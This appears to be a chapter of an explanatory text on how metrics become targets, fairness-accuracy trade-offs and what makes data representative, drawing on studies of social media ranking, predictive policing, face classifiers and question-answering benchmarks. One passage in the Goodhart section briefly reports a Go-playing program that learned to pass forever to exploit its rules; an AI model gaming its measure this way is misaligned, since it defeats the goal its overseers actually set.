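In 100 cases, P avoids six wrong decisions but adds 1,200 days of waiting, or 200 days for each wrong decision avoided. A claimant with savings might accept that, but one who faces eviction next week probably wouldn't. An office that ranked the rules by accuracy alone would choose P even if it took a year, which amounts to treating claimants' time as worthless.

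### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart proposed his law in 1975. Central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had a stable relationship with it, but in most cases the relationship broke down once the banks adopted the target. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) quotes the popular version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

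They also summarise David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's list of four ways this can happen. The examples here apply it to the benefits office.

- **Regressional:** the measure equals the goal plus some error, so the highest score is partly luck.
- **Extremal:** a relationship that normally holds fails at the extremes. Quick decisions may be a sign of good management, but not if staff spend one minute on each claim.
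- **Causal:** the measure and the goal go together, but changing one doesn't change the other. Simple claims need few letters and usually get correct decisions, but sending fewer letters won't make decisions on difficult claims correct.
- **Adversarial:** people manipulate the measure.

Some measures remain useful when they become targets, so the popular version of Goodhart's law is too sweeping. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) argues that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how the goal is related to the discrepancy between goal and measure, and on how often the measure takes extreme values.

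Suppose developers test 300 versions of a model, half with a true accuracy of 80% and half with 84%. If every test result is within one percentage point of the true accuracy, the version with the highest score will be one of the better ones. But if each test has a 1% chance of being faulty and reporting 99% regardless of the version's accuracy, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 tests is faulty. In that case, the version with the highest score is as likely to be one of the worse ones as one of the better ones, even though nobody has cheated.

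Where jobs or money depend on the number, people may also cheat. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood of the targets that the English health service set in the 2000s. To meet targets for emergency waiting times, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations so they could move staff to the emergency department. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. According to official figures, hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been seen that quickly.

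The two figures show that the official number had become a poor guide to what patients experienced. Gaming may not explain the whole gap, because some patients may have misremembered. The figures also don't show whether waits fell after the target was introduced.

Software can exploit a measure without anyone intending it to. In one attempt to recreate AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the computer player learned to pass forever when the rules allowed it. People can also exploit the measures that software uses, such as those in the essay-grading programs used in at least 22 US states. These programs rely on features such as vocabulary and sentence length, and computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words scores well.

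### Work that nobody counts

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled what happens to unmeasured work. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

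In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer benefits from all of them but sees only certain results, each with some random error, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for those results. With one measured result, the job is worth this much to the worker:

fixed pay + expected bonus − cost of effort − ½*r*α²σ²

Here α is the bonus rate, σ² is the variance of the measurement error and *r* is how much the worker dislikes risk. The last term is the worker's loss from having pay depend on luck. Economists already knew that this loss was a reason to keep bonuses small. Holmstrom and Milgrom added another, which applies even if the result is measured accurately.

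They mainly consider a worker for whom an hour on one task is always as tiring as an hour on another. Suppose a caseworker works 40 hours a week, partly deciding claims, which the office counts, and partly helping claimants to gather evidence, which it doesn't. On a fixed wage she doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she follows her manager's request to spend 20 hours on each. Any bonus for deciding claims, however small, gives her a reason to spend all her time deciding them.

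Suppose the office needs both tasks, and its benefit is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. The even split produces 20 × 20, or 400. If the bonus leads her to work 44 hours, all of them deciding claims, the benefit is 44 × 0, or zero. She works longer and the office's figures improve, but the office would have done better to pay a fixed wage.

This result assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. It is also more extreme than what happens in practice, because a caseworker who cares about claimants won't abandon them for a small bonus. The model's more general result is that the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for time.

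Employers can also give the tasks to different people. The office could pay one person a bonus for deciding claims and another a fixed wage for helping claimants. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a magazine may pay freelancers by the word but its staff reporters a fixed wage. Such examples fit the theory, though they could have other explanations.

The model describes people who divide their working week between tasks, which a program trained to predict errors doesn't do. But if headquarters ranked benefits offices by how many errors their software found, managers would have a reason to move staff from helping claimants to checking flagged files.

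### What Twitter users saw and what they wanted

Many social media companies choose which posts to show first based on engagement, meaning clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how well this served 806 American users of Twitter, now called X (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025).

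Milli and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each participant. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

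The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one in standard deviations, which measure how much feeds normally vary between users. If that variation follows a bell curve, an increase of 0.47 would move a typical feed from the middle of the range to above about 68% of chronological feeds.

| Outcome | Difference in the engagement feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
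| Partisanship of the tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents in the tweets | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement feed, so by the company's measure it was the better feed. Users also wanted its tweets very slightly more overall, but they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

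This is good evidence of a trade-off between engagement and what people say they want from political content. It is weaker evidence for Goodhart's law, because the researchers compared two feeds at a single point in time and didn't test whether engagement had been a better guide to what people want before Twitter began to optimise it.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that followed users' stated preferences. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets as 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement feed, and they made readers happier.

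Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side. So "what users want" is not a neutral replacement for engagement either, and someone has to decide whether to correct it.

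The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. Nobody used the new feed, so the study can't show whether people would have spent less time on it.

Some kinds of engagement seem to be worse guides to people's values than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. The correlation between the two rankings of values, which is 1 if they match and −1 if they are opposite, was 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed but −0.15 for what the algorithm promoted.

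People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, perhaps because people reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers haven't yet tested whether replies cause the mismatch, and only 149 participants provided usable data on their engagement. If replies are the cause, X could reduce the mismatch just by lowering the weight on replies, and still rank posts by engagement.

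### Does a second goal cost engagement?

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative added news from reliable sources, and another moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity.

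Across the five alternatives, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other fell by an average of about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. This gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so this reversed about two and a half years of growth. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

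A platform can therefore pursue another goal without necessarily reducing the time users spend on it. The benefit was also small, about 0.03 standard deviations on the researchers' main index of polarisation. People reported slightly worse experiences, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. They expect a larger effect if a platform changed its own ranking, because the change would also reach its phone app and people who write posts would adapt.

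### When fairness costs almost no accuracy

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) tests whether a fairer system must be less accurate, as researchers often assume. It examines four problems where an organisation can help or inspect only a limited number of cases.

| Problem | What the model selects | Groups compared |
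|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of returning to jail | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections in San José, California | Buildings likely to have serious violations | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| School dropout in El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of leaving | Students who are old for their grade, and others |
| Crowdfunding for US classrooms | 1,000 projects at risk of going unfunded | Poorer and richer schools |

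The researchers measured accuracy by precision (the share of selected cases that had the outcome) and fairness by comparing groups' recall (the share of cases with the outcome that the model selected). At first, recall in Kansas was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and disparities in El Salvador were as large as 250%. The researchers then set a different threshold for each group to equalise recall, and tested these thresholds on later data. The disparities shrank considerably, while precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four problems.

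For example, suppose a programme with 500 places replaces 20 people from one group with 20 from another. If 50% of those who lose their places would have had the outcome, compared with 48% of their replacements, then on average the programme reaches 0.4 fewer such people and its precision falls by 0.08 percentage points.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that accuracy would fall more where a programme has many places, or where the model predicts much less well for one group. They equalised only one measure, and the fairness theorems still apply, so gaps on other measures may have remained or grown.

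Pursuing a second goal can also take almost nothing away from the first when several models score about equally well but treat individuals differently, which is called model multiplicity. Two models could each decide 900 of 1,000 cases correctly and still disagree about 200 people, if they made their 100 mistakes on different cases. A developer with several such models can choose the one that does best on the second measure, as when the ACLU retrained Allegheny County's tool without probation data.

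Having several similarly accurate models only helps if one of them does well on the second measure. In Rodolfa and colleagues' test on the Kansas data, every unadjusted model had a significant racial disparity, so the county could not have solved the problem by choosing carefully among them. A choice between models that makes no difference to the developer can also matter a great deal to the 200 people whose results depend on it.

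### If the records are wrong

In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) point out that biased records can make a measured trade-off between fairness and accuracy an illusion, because accuracy usually means agreement with the records. Their example is American lenders' history of refusing loans to qualified Black applicants and treating them as likely defaulters.

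Suppose 100 Black applicants would all repay a loan, but the records wrongly label 20 of them as defaulters.

| | Accuracy according to the records | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model X rejects the 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Model Y accepts everyone | 80% | 100% |

An analyst who trusted the records would report that Y's fairness lowered its accuracy by 20 percentage points, when Y was really 20 points more accurate.

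The same objection weakens findings that there is no trade-off. In the Kansas project, the recorded outcome was a return to jail, which depends on whom the police arrest as well as on who needs help. The adjusted model predicted returns to jail about as well as the original, but this doesn't show that it was as good at finding people who needed mental health care. Recall was calculated from the same records, so it is also uncertain whether recall was equal between groups.

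Cooper and Abrams also object to treating fairness and accuracy as a trade-off. They note that researchers write about the "cost of fairness" but seldom about the cost of accuracy, so only fairness has to be justified. De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics*, likewise call the assumption of a trade-off "often mistaken or short-sighted".

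Trade-offs also depend on what data developers have. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of a health questionnaire that asks about a "red rash", which is a useful sign of illness only on some skin colours. A clinic using that questionnaire might be able to improve results for dark-skinned patients only by making them worse for others. With a better question, it could improve accuracy and fairness together. Trade-offs can still exist, but an analyst who finds one should check whether better data would remove it.

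### Would several metrics be better?

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics, which are harder to game than one, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people a system affects. They cite a report that the law firm Clifford Chance stopped basing bonuses only on billable hours and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring.

The English hospitals show how this could help. If officials had also counted cancellations, a hospital that cancelled operations to shorten emergency waits would have looked worse. The patient survey did reveal a problem that did not appear in the official figures.

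Averaging several measures, which *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* suggests as a remedy, can also reduce random error. If nine measures of the same goal each have an independent error of about six points, their average has an error of about two, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of measures. But if all nine come from records that share a bias, the average will have that bias too. Arrests, charges and convictions, for example, all miss the offences the police ignored.

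Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that counting one more task protects that task but still leaves staff with a reason to neglect whatever remains uncounted. Qualitative accounts can capture some of this uncounted work, but Nguyen argues that when institutions combine data, they lose the details that depend on context.

Metrics may also need to change over time. *When Metrics Replace Values*, which discusses how US hospitals count emergency patients who leave without being seen, recommends treating payment-linked measures as provisional, reviewing them regularly and making them easy to retire. But frequent changes make it harder to compare one year with another. *Building less-flawed metrics* notes more generally that many desirable properties of metrics are in tension.

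Thomas and Uminsky advise against combining a set of metrics into a single score. Keeping the metrics separate works for an office that wants to understand how it is doing. But an office that has to choose between P and Q will give some weight to accuracy and some to speed, whether or not anyone writes the weights down.

### Seeing the options before fixing a rule

The office can narrow the choice before it discusses weights. Suppose it finds three more rules.

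| Rule | Cases decided correctly | Days |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 20 |
| Q | 84% | 8 |
| R | 83% | 15 |
| S | 88% | 12 |
| T | 86% | 11 |

R is slower and less accurate than Q, so nobody who cares about accuracy and speed has a reason to choose it. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other available rule is better on one measure and at least as good on the rest. The results of such rules form the Pareto frontier, which here consists of P, Q, S and T. An office that uses R can improve both measures by switching to Q, but once an office is on the frontier, it has to give up some of one measure to get more of the other.

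If a percentage point of correctness is worth *w* days, each rule's score is *w* times its percentage of correct decisions, minus the days it takes. Q has the highest score if *w* is below 1, S if it is between 1 and 4, and P if it is above 4. When Q was the only alternative, P scored higher once *w* was above 2, so a trade-off between two options can look quite different once someone finds a third.

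T is on the frontier but never has the highest score, because it beats Q only if *w* is above 1.5 and beats S only if *w* is below 0.5. The office could do better than T by assigning each claim at random to Q or S, which would give an average of 86% correct in 10 days. Claimants might reasonably object to a lottery deciding how carefully the office treats their claim.

Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, propose that everyone with a stake in a decision should see the frontier before anyone chooses a rule. They also want it to show benefits and harms to people instead of accuracy and error rates. One axis shows the decision-maker's benefit, such as a bank's profit. The other shows how fairly the rule distributes benefits among groups of applicants, according to a chosen theory of justice.

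They illustrate this with German credit data. If fairness means making the worst-off group as well off as possible, a bank that sets separate rules for each group can keep about 98% of its maximum benefit. If fairness means removing any gap between groups, it keeps less than 75%. A regulator who required equality without seeing these figures might not realise how much benefit the bank would lose, or that it could keep almost all of it under another conception of fairness.

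In tests on five data sets, two of them synthetic, Gupta and colleagues found that randomised rules often achieved more equality for the same benefit to the decision-maker. This is because, as in the example of Q and S, mixing two rules can fill a gap between them. The researchers acknowledge that using such rules depends on whether people find them morally acceptable, and that separate rules for each group raise legal and ethical concerns.

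Seeing the options first suits officials who, as Lindblom observed, discover what they value by comparing actual policies. But a chart that plots equal treatment against the bank's profit could encourage people to bargain over equal treatment. If applicants have a right to it, lost profit may not be a good reason to deny it. The office could deal with this by removing any rule that violates claimants' rights before drawing the frontier.

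The frontier also depends on the numbers people put into it. Gupta and colleagues had to specify how much a loan or a refusal was worth to the bank and to each applicant, and different values could produce a different curve. The frontier also omits anything that isn't measured on one of its axes. The benefits office might choose S from the table and learn only later, from complaints, that staff decide claims in 12 days because they have stopped answering the phone.

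## Whether any data set can be neutrally representative

The benefits office calculated the speed and accuracy of its rules from past cases. Even if it chose its goals carefully, it can reach the wrong conclusion if those cases are a poor guide to the people it will deal with next. The usual advice is to use representative data, but people mean several things by "representative". Some of these meanings conflict, so choosing between them is not a purely statistical matter.

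### Four meanings of "representative"

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word "representativeness" through more than a century of debate. Data are representative if they can stand for something larger, but ideas differ about what this takes. Suppose the office has 1,000 applications, 200 of them from self-employed people, and wants to study 100.

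| Meaning | What the office would need |
|---|---|
| Typical | Files that resemble the ordinary case, such as an employee with one job |
| Proportionate | 20 files from self-employed applicants and 80 from others |
| Covering all kinds | At least a few files from every kind of applicant, however rare |
| Supporting accurate inference | Files chosen so that staff can estimate the error rate for all 1,000 and say how far off the estimate might be |

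A sample of 50 self-employed applicants and 50 others is not proportionate. Staff can still draw accurate inferences from it if they choose the files at random within each group, then count each self-employed applicant's file as four applications and each other file as 16.

Typical cases can be especially misleading. Chasalow and Levy discuss *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Helen and Robert Lynd. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", but also one with few Black or foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city. They left out the Black children's answers when they reported how schoolchildren had responded to questions such as whether the white race was the best on earth. Newspapers still treated the book as a scientific portrait of the country.

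### From a miniature to a method

Most official statisticians in the nineteenth century tried to count everyone. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute studying a carefully chosen part of the population instead. One critic replied that "one cannot replace by calculation the real observation of facts".

Kiaer wanted the sample to be an "approximate miniature" of the population. He compared the sample to a small barrel and the population to a large one. If scoops from every part of both barrels show the same mixture, people can examine the small barrel and draw conclusions about the large one. He tried to make a miniature in two ways. In one, he picked people by an arbitrary rule, such as the first letter of their surname, so that nobody's preferences could affect the choice. In the other, he used the census to match the country's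 industries and geography, and told fieldworkers to visit rich and poor homes as well as middle-class ones.

After an earthquake in 1923 interrupted work on Japan's census, statisticians tabulated a sample of every thousandth household. According to *Boundaries of Statistical Inference* (2020), the results agreed with the full tabulation, which took much longer to finish.

In 1926 the Institute endorsed both of Kiaer's approaches, by then known as random and purposive selection. Neyman (1934) argued in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* that they were not equally good. His main example came from Italy, where Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to save about 15% of the 1921 census forms before the rest were destroyed. They kept the forms from 29 of the country's 214 districts, chosen so that the averages of seven characteristics matched the national ones. The averages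 of other characteristics often didn't match, and the spread of values matched even less well, including for some of the seven.

Gini and Galvani began to doubt that "a generally representative sample" had any precise meaning. Neyman thought it did, but suggested defining a representative method instead. He called a method representative if it lets researchers calculate a range that will miss the true value no more often than a limit they set in advance, such as one time in 100, whatever the population is like.

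Random sampling meets this standard, and Neyman recommended a version called stratified sampling, in which researchers divide the population into groups and sample at random within each. Gini and Galvani's method does not, because its accuracy depends on how the matched characteristics relate to the others, which nobody can check without a much bigger study. Neyman also compared picking a few huge districts to staking £100 on a single bet. Someone who makes a hundred £1 bets at even odds can be fairly sure of losing no more than about £15 or £20.

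### The case for random selection

Random selection is the best candidate for a neutral way to choose data, because the researcher's opinions can't affect which names are drawn and Neyman's guarantee doesn't depend on any theory about the population. A claimants' charity and a finance ministry might disagree about whether self-employed people make more mistakes, but they could still agree beforehand to accept the results of a random audit. In the terms used earlier, the method is even-handed and probably mutually acceptable.

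Random sampling also protects against differences that nobody has thought of. A sample matched on age and income may be badly skewed on something the researchers never measured, such as reading ability. A random sample can be skewed too, but researchers can calculate how likely a large error is.

American farm statistics show why expert judgement is not always a good substitute. From the 1860s, the US Department of Agriculture relied on volunteers, whom it valued because they were better than other farmers at judging local crops. By the 1920s the figures had proved inaccurate, partly because neighbours misled the volunteers. The department began asking farmers only about their own farms, and eventually adopted random sampling. Chasalow and Levy point out that the change had a drawback, since farmers who had helped produce the statistics became people whom officials selected and questioned.

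Random selection is fair only on average. If researchers pick 100 people at random from a large population that is half men and half women, one sex will make up at least 60 of the 100 about 6% of the time. Stratifying by sex would prevent this imbalance. Refusals are harder to deal with, because people who decline to answer may differ from those who agree.

Even a perfectly random draw only determines which people on a list enter the sample. Someone still has to choose the list, the period it covers, the groups to compare and the number of people to take from each.

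### Which population, and which year?

If the benefits office samples its past applicants, it can estimate how often applicants make mistakes, but not how many people are entitled to help and never apply, because those people aren't in the sample. A sample of all adults would include them, along with many people who will never need the benefit. Each sample is better for one of these questions, but neither is more neutral. The public-service records behind Allegheny County's screening tool raise the same issue, because they contain little about families who pay for help privately.

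Choosing a population can also involve assumptions about who matters. Chasalow and Levy report the historian Sarah Igo's finding that early Gallup polls included too few women, immigrants, African Americans and people with low incomes, partly because the pollsters did not consider them likely voters. George Gallup nevertheless advertised the polls as a way to restore the voice of the common man.

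All data describe the past, so someone also has to judge whether the past is a good guide. If the office simplified its forms in January, a random sample of last year's files would accurately describe mistakes that applicants no longer have a reason to make.

In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers but paid them only two-thirds of the benefit. The insurers cited the 1870 census and other figures showing that Black Americans died younger, and argued that this would always be so. Campaigners, who won laws against the practice in several northern states, replied that the figures reflected slavery and its aftermath, so death rates could change. Later data could test that factual claim. They also argued that equal treatment was a right even if the figures remained accurate, which no sample, however representative, could have refuted.

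### How much error should each group bear?

Even after everyone has agreed on the population, the period and the groups, researchers have to decide how to divide the sample between the groups. Suppose 90% of a population belongs to a majority group and 10% to a minority, and researchers can afford to question 1,000 people. They want to estimate the share of each group that has some characteristic, and the true share is 50% in both.

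The standard error measures how far a sample's estimate typically falls from the truth. For a share *p* and a random sample of *n* people, it is:

standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

1. A proportional sample contains 900 people from the majority and 100 from the minority.
2. The majority's standard error is √(0.25/900), or about 1.7 percentage points.
3. The minority's is √(0.25/100), or 5 points.
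4. To estimate the share for the whole population, researchers weight the two results by 0.9 and 0.1. The standard error is √(0.9² × 0.25/900 + 0.1² × 0.25/100), or about 1.6 points.

The table compares this with two other ways of dividing the 1,000 places, using the same weights for the overall estimate.

| Sample (majority/minority) | Standard error for the majority | Standard error for the minority | Standard error overall |
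|---|---|---|---|
| 900/100 | 1.7 points | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 750/250 | 1.8 points | 3.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 500/500 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |

All three samples are random and support unbiased estimates. The proportional one is the best choice for someone who cares only about the overall figure, but its estimate for the minority is three times as uncertain as its estimate for the majority. An estimate will usually fall within two standard errors of the truth, so the researchers could easily report a minority rate of 41% or 59%. A proportional sample would need 9,000 people to give the minority a standard error of 1.7 points as well.

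The equal sample removes this difference but makes the other two estimates less precise. The 750/250 sample looks like a sensible compromise because it makes the estimate for the minority much better with little loss of precision for everyone else. Choosing it still means deciding how much a precise figure for a small group is worth.

Proportional samples are not always best, even for the overall figure. Neyman showed that the overall estimate is most precise when each group's sample is proportional to the group's size multiplied by how much its members vary. Suppose the researchers want to know average weekly income, which has a standard deviation of £100 in the majority and £300 in the minority. Multiplying size by standard deviation gives 0.9 × 100 = 90 for the majority and 0.1 × 300 = 30 for the minority, so the minority should get a quarter of the places. Moving from 900 majority and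 100 minority places to 750 and 250 lowers the overall standard error from £4.24 to £3.79.

Neyman also gave a reason to use proportional samples by default. Gini and Galvani could not know what later researchers would want to study, and a sample tailored to the wrong question can be worse than a proportional one. This is a good argument for sampling proportionally in an archive with no particular purpose, but a weaker one for doing so in an automated decision system, whose developers know what they want it to predict and usually know which groups they worry about.

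Developers face a similar choice with training data. A system that learns from 900 examples of one group and 100 of another may well make more mistakes about the smaller group, even if those numbers match the groups' shares of the population. Chasalow and Levy note that "representation bias" can mean either this problem or a sample that isn't proportionate to the population, so fixing one kind of bias can create the other.

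### Racial categories

No sample can be Kiaer's miniature of the population in every respect. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics produce more than a million combinations, so a sample of 1,000 must leave most of them out. Someone has to decide which characteristics matter, and race is often among them.

Official racial categories differ between countries and change over time. US federal standards counted people of Middle Eastern or North African descent as white until 2024, when the government gave them their own category. A researcher using the old categories could not have found out whether a system treated this group worse than other people counted as white.

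Broad categories can hide large differences. Suppose a sample contains 100 people whom officials classify as Asian, 80 from one community and 20 from another. If a system wrongly flags 10% of the larger community and 40% of the smaller one, an auditor who looks only at the official category will report a rate of 16%. Splitting the category would reveal the problem, but the estimate for the smaller community would be very uncertain because it is based on only 20 people. Finer categories therefore need larger samples, or a decision to sample small communities at more than their share of the population.

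The best category depends on what researchers want to know. A study of police stops may need the race that officers perceived, whereas a health survey might need data on ancestry or diet. So people can give good reasons for using a racial category without claiming that it is the natural way to divide humanity.

### When police records describe the police

Institutional records are seldom a random sample. Predictive policing is the best-known example of the problems this can cause. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) examined how far records of drug crime in Oakland, California, reflected where police had looked.

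The researchers had no complete list of drug crimes to compare with police records, so they estimated drug use by combining a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics with a national health survey that asked people about their drug use. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

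Lum and Isaac then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading vendor, and recorded where it would have sent officers each day in 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. PredPol's founders had called the system race-neutral because it used only the type, place and time of past crimes. In Lum and Isaac's view, such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime".

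Their estimate of drug use was imperfect because it came from national data and assumed that people commit drug offences near home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that most drug use happens indoors. She added that the records included reports that led to no arrest, so the result did not depend on arrests alone.

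New patrols can then make the records even less representative. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but the records show 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. Each day the software sends a patrol to the neighbourhood with more recorded offences, and the patrol records one more. After 100 days the records show 111 offences in the first neighbourhood and still 10 in the second.

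*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove why such loops occur. In the model, crimes reported by the public weaken the loop but can't remove it. Developers can remove it by adjusting the data that go into the software, much like weighting a survey. If police found 90 offences in 90 days in one neighbourhood and 10 offences in 10 days in the other, both have one offence per day of patrol. This only works if police visit both neighbourhoods and record how much time they spend in each.

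PredPol objected that its product did not predict drug crime. Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reported that the company left out drug offences because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) also pointed out that Lum and Isaac had not studied any predictions that police had used.

Two of PredPol's founders co-wrote the most direct test, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). In three divisions of the Los Angeles police, officers received a daily map of 20 small areas to patrol, drawn by either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests inside the marked areas roughly doubled when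 the algorithm chose them, but recorded crime there also doubled or nearly doubled.

This is good evidence that the software did not make racial disparities in arrests worse than the analysts did. Brantingham and colleagues accept that it doesn't show the arrests were fair, because the analysts' maps could have had the same bias. They also largely agree with Lum and Isaac that pessimism may be warranted if developers use data on arrests or on crimes that police have discretion to pursue. Neither burglary reports nor drug records are a random sample of crime, because a burglary report usually depends on a victim's decision to call the police, while a drug record depends more on where officers search.

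Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Researchers still lack a full record of crime to check predictive policing systems against. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which uses data from Baltimore, has to assume that the police database contains every crime, though it states that this assumption is false.

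### Whose faces?

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) showed how an unrepresentative test can hide a system's failures. They examined products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. People with lighter skin made up about 80% of one existing collection of test photographs and about 86% of another.

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own data set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They compared people by skin type instead of race, because racial labels vary between countries and people with the same label can look very different. In a follow-up study, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the products after the companies had updated them.

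| Product | Errors on lighter-skinned men, 2018 study | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 study | Errors on darker-skinned women after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The new collection worked because it included enough people from each group that the researchers wanted to compare. It did not match the make-up of any population, since members of parliament are unusual people and the six countries contain a small part of humanity. The researchers also chose how to categorise people. They divided a six-point scale of skin types, which dermatologists use to predict sunburn, into "lighter" and "darker", and they labelled everyone as male or female because the products did.

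The improvement shows that companies can sometimes fix this kind of error quickly once someone measures it. But better data could not settle what the software should be used for. In 2020 IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft restricted sales to US police. Two years later Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guessed people's gender, partly because of doubts about whether software should do this at all.

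### Whose questions?

Benchmarks that test language models on facts raise the same problem as data sets of faces. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, read the papers that introduced 30 widely used benchmarks and analysed the questions in 20 of them. They identified people and places in the questions and looked up details such as gender, religion and location in Wikidata, a public database.

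All but one of the 30 benchmarks were entirely in English, and fewer than half of the papers mentioned the benchmark's language. People had written or labelled material for 29 of the benchmarks, but none of the papers gave those people's age, gender or ethnicity. Two-thirds of the papers used "diverse" or "diversity", but to describe things like varied topics or vocabulary.

The questions were skewed too. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 benchmarks with enough data to compare. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the United States made up 56% of the place names. CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, had 179 questions with words such as "he" or "man" and 49 with words such as "she" or "woman".

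Kraft and colleagues suspected that these patterns reflected who had made the benchmarks, since the researchers worked mainly at North American institutions. They could not test this because the papers contained too little information about the people involved.

Whether the skew is a fault depends on what the questions should represent. BoolQ's questions came from Google searches, so its focus on the United States may reflect fairly accurately what people searching in English wanted to know, though it would poorly reflect what people around the world want to know. Branford and Kraft argue that a benchmark is misleading if people promote it as a test of world knowledge but most of its questions concern the West.

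The mixture of questions can change the score a lot. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of questions about Western countries and 60% of questions about other countries. Its score will be 91.5% if nine-tenths of the questions are about Western countries, and 77.5% if half are. Reporting the two results separately would avoid the choice of mixture, but someone would still have to decide which countries count as Western.

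The gender imbalance in CommonsenseQA is harder to defend. One of its questions asks what a man working hard on his sculpture was practising, and the answer would be the same for a woman. The designers could have balanced such questions with almost no effort. By contrast, the GPQA paper, which introduces a set of difficult science questions, says openly that they are not a representative sample of the questions scientists face.

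### The cost of being counted

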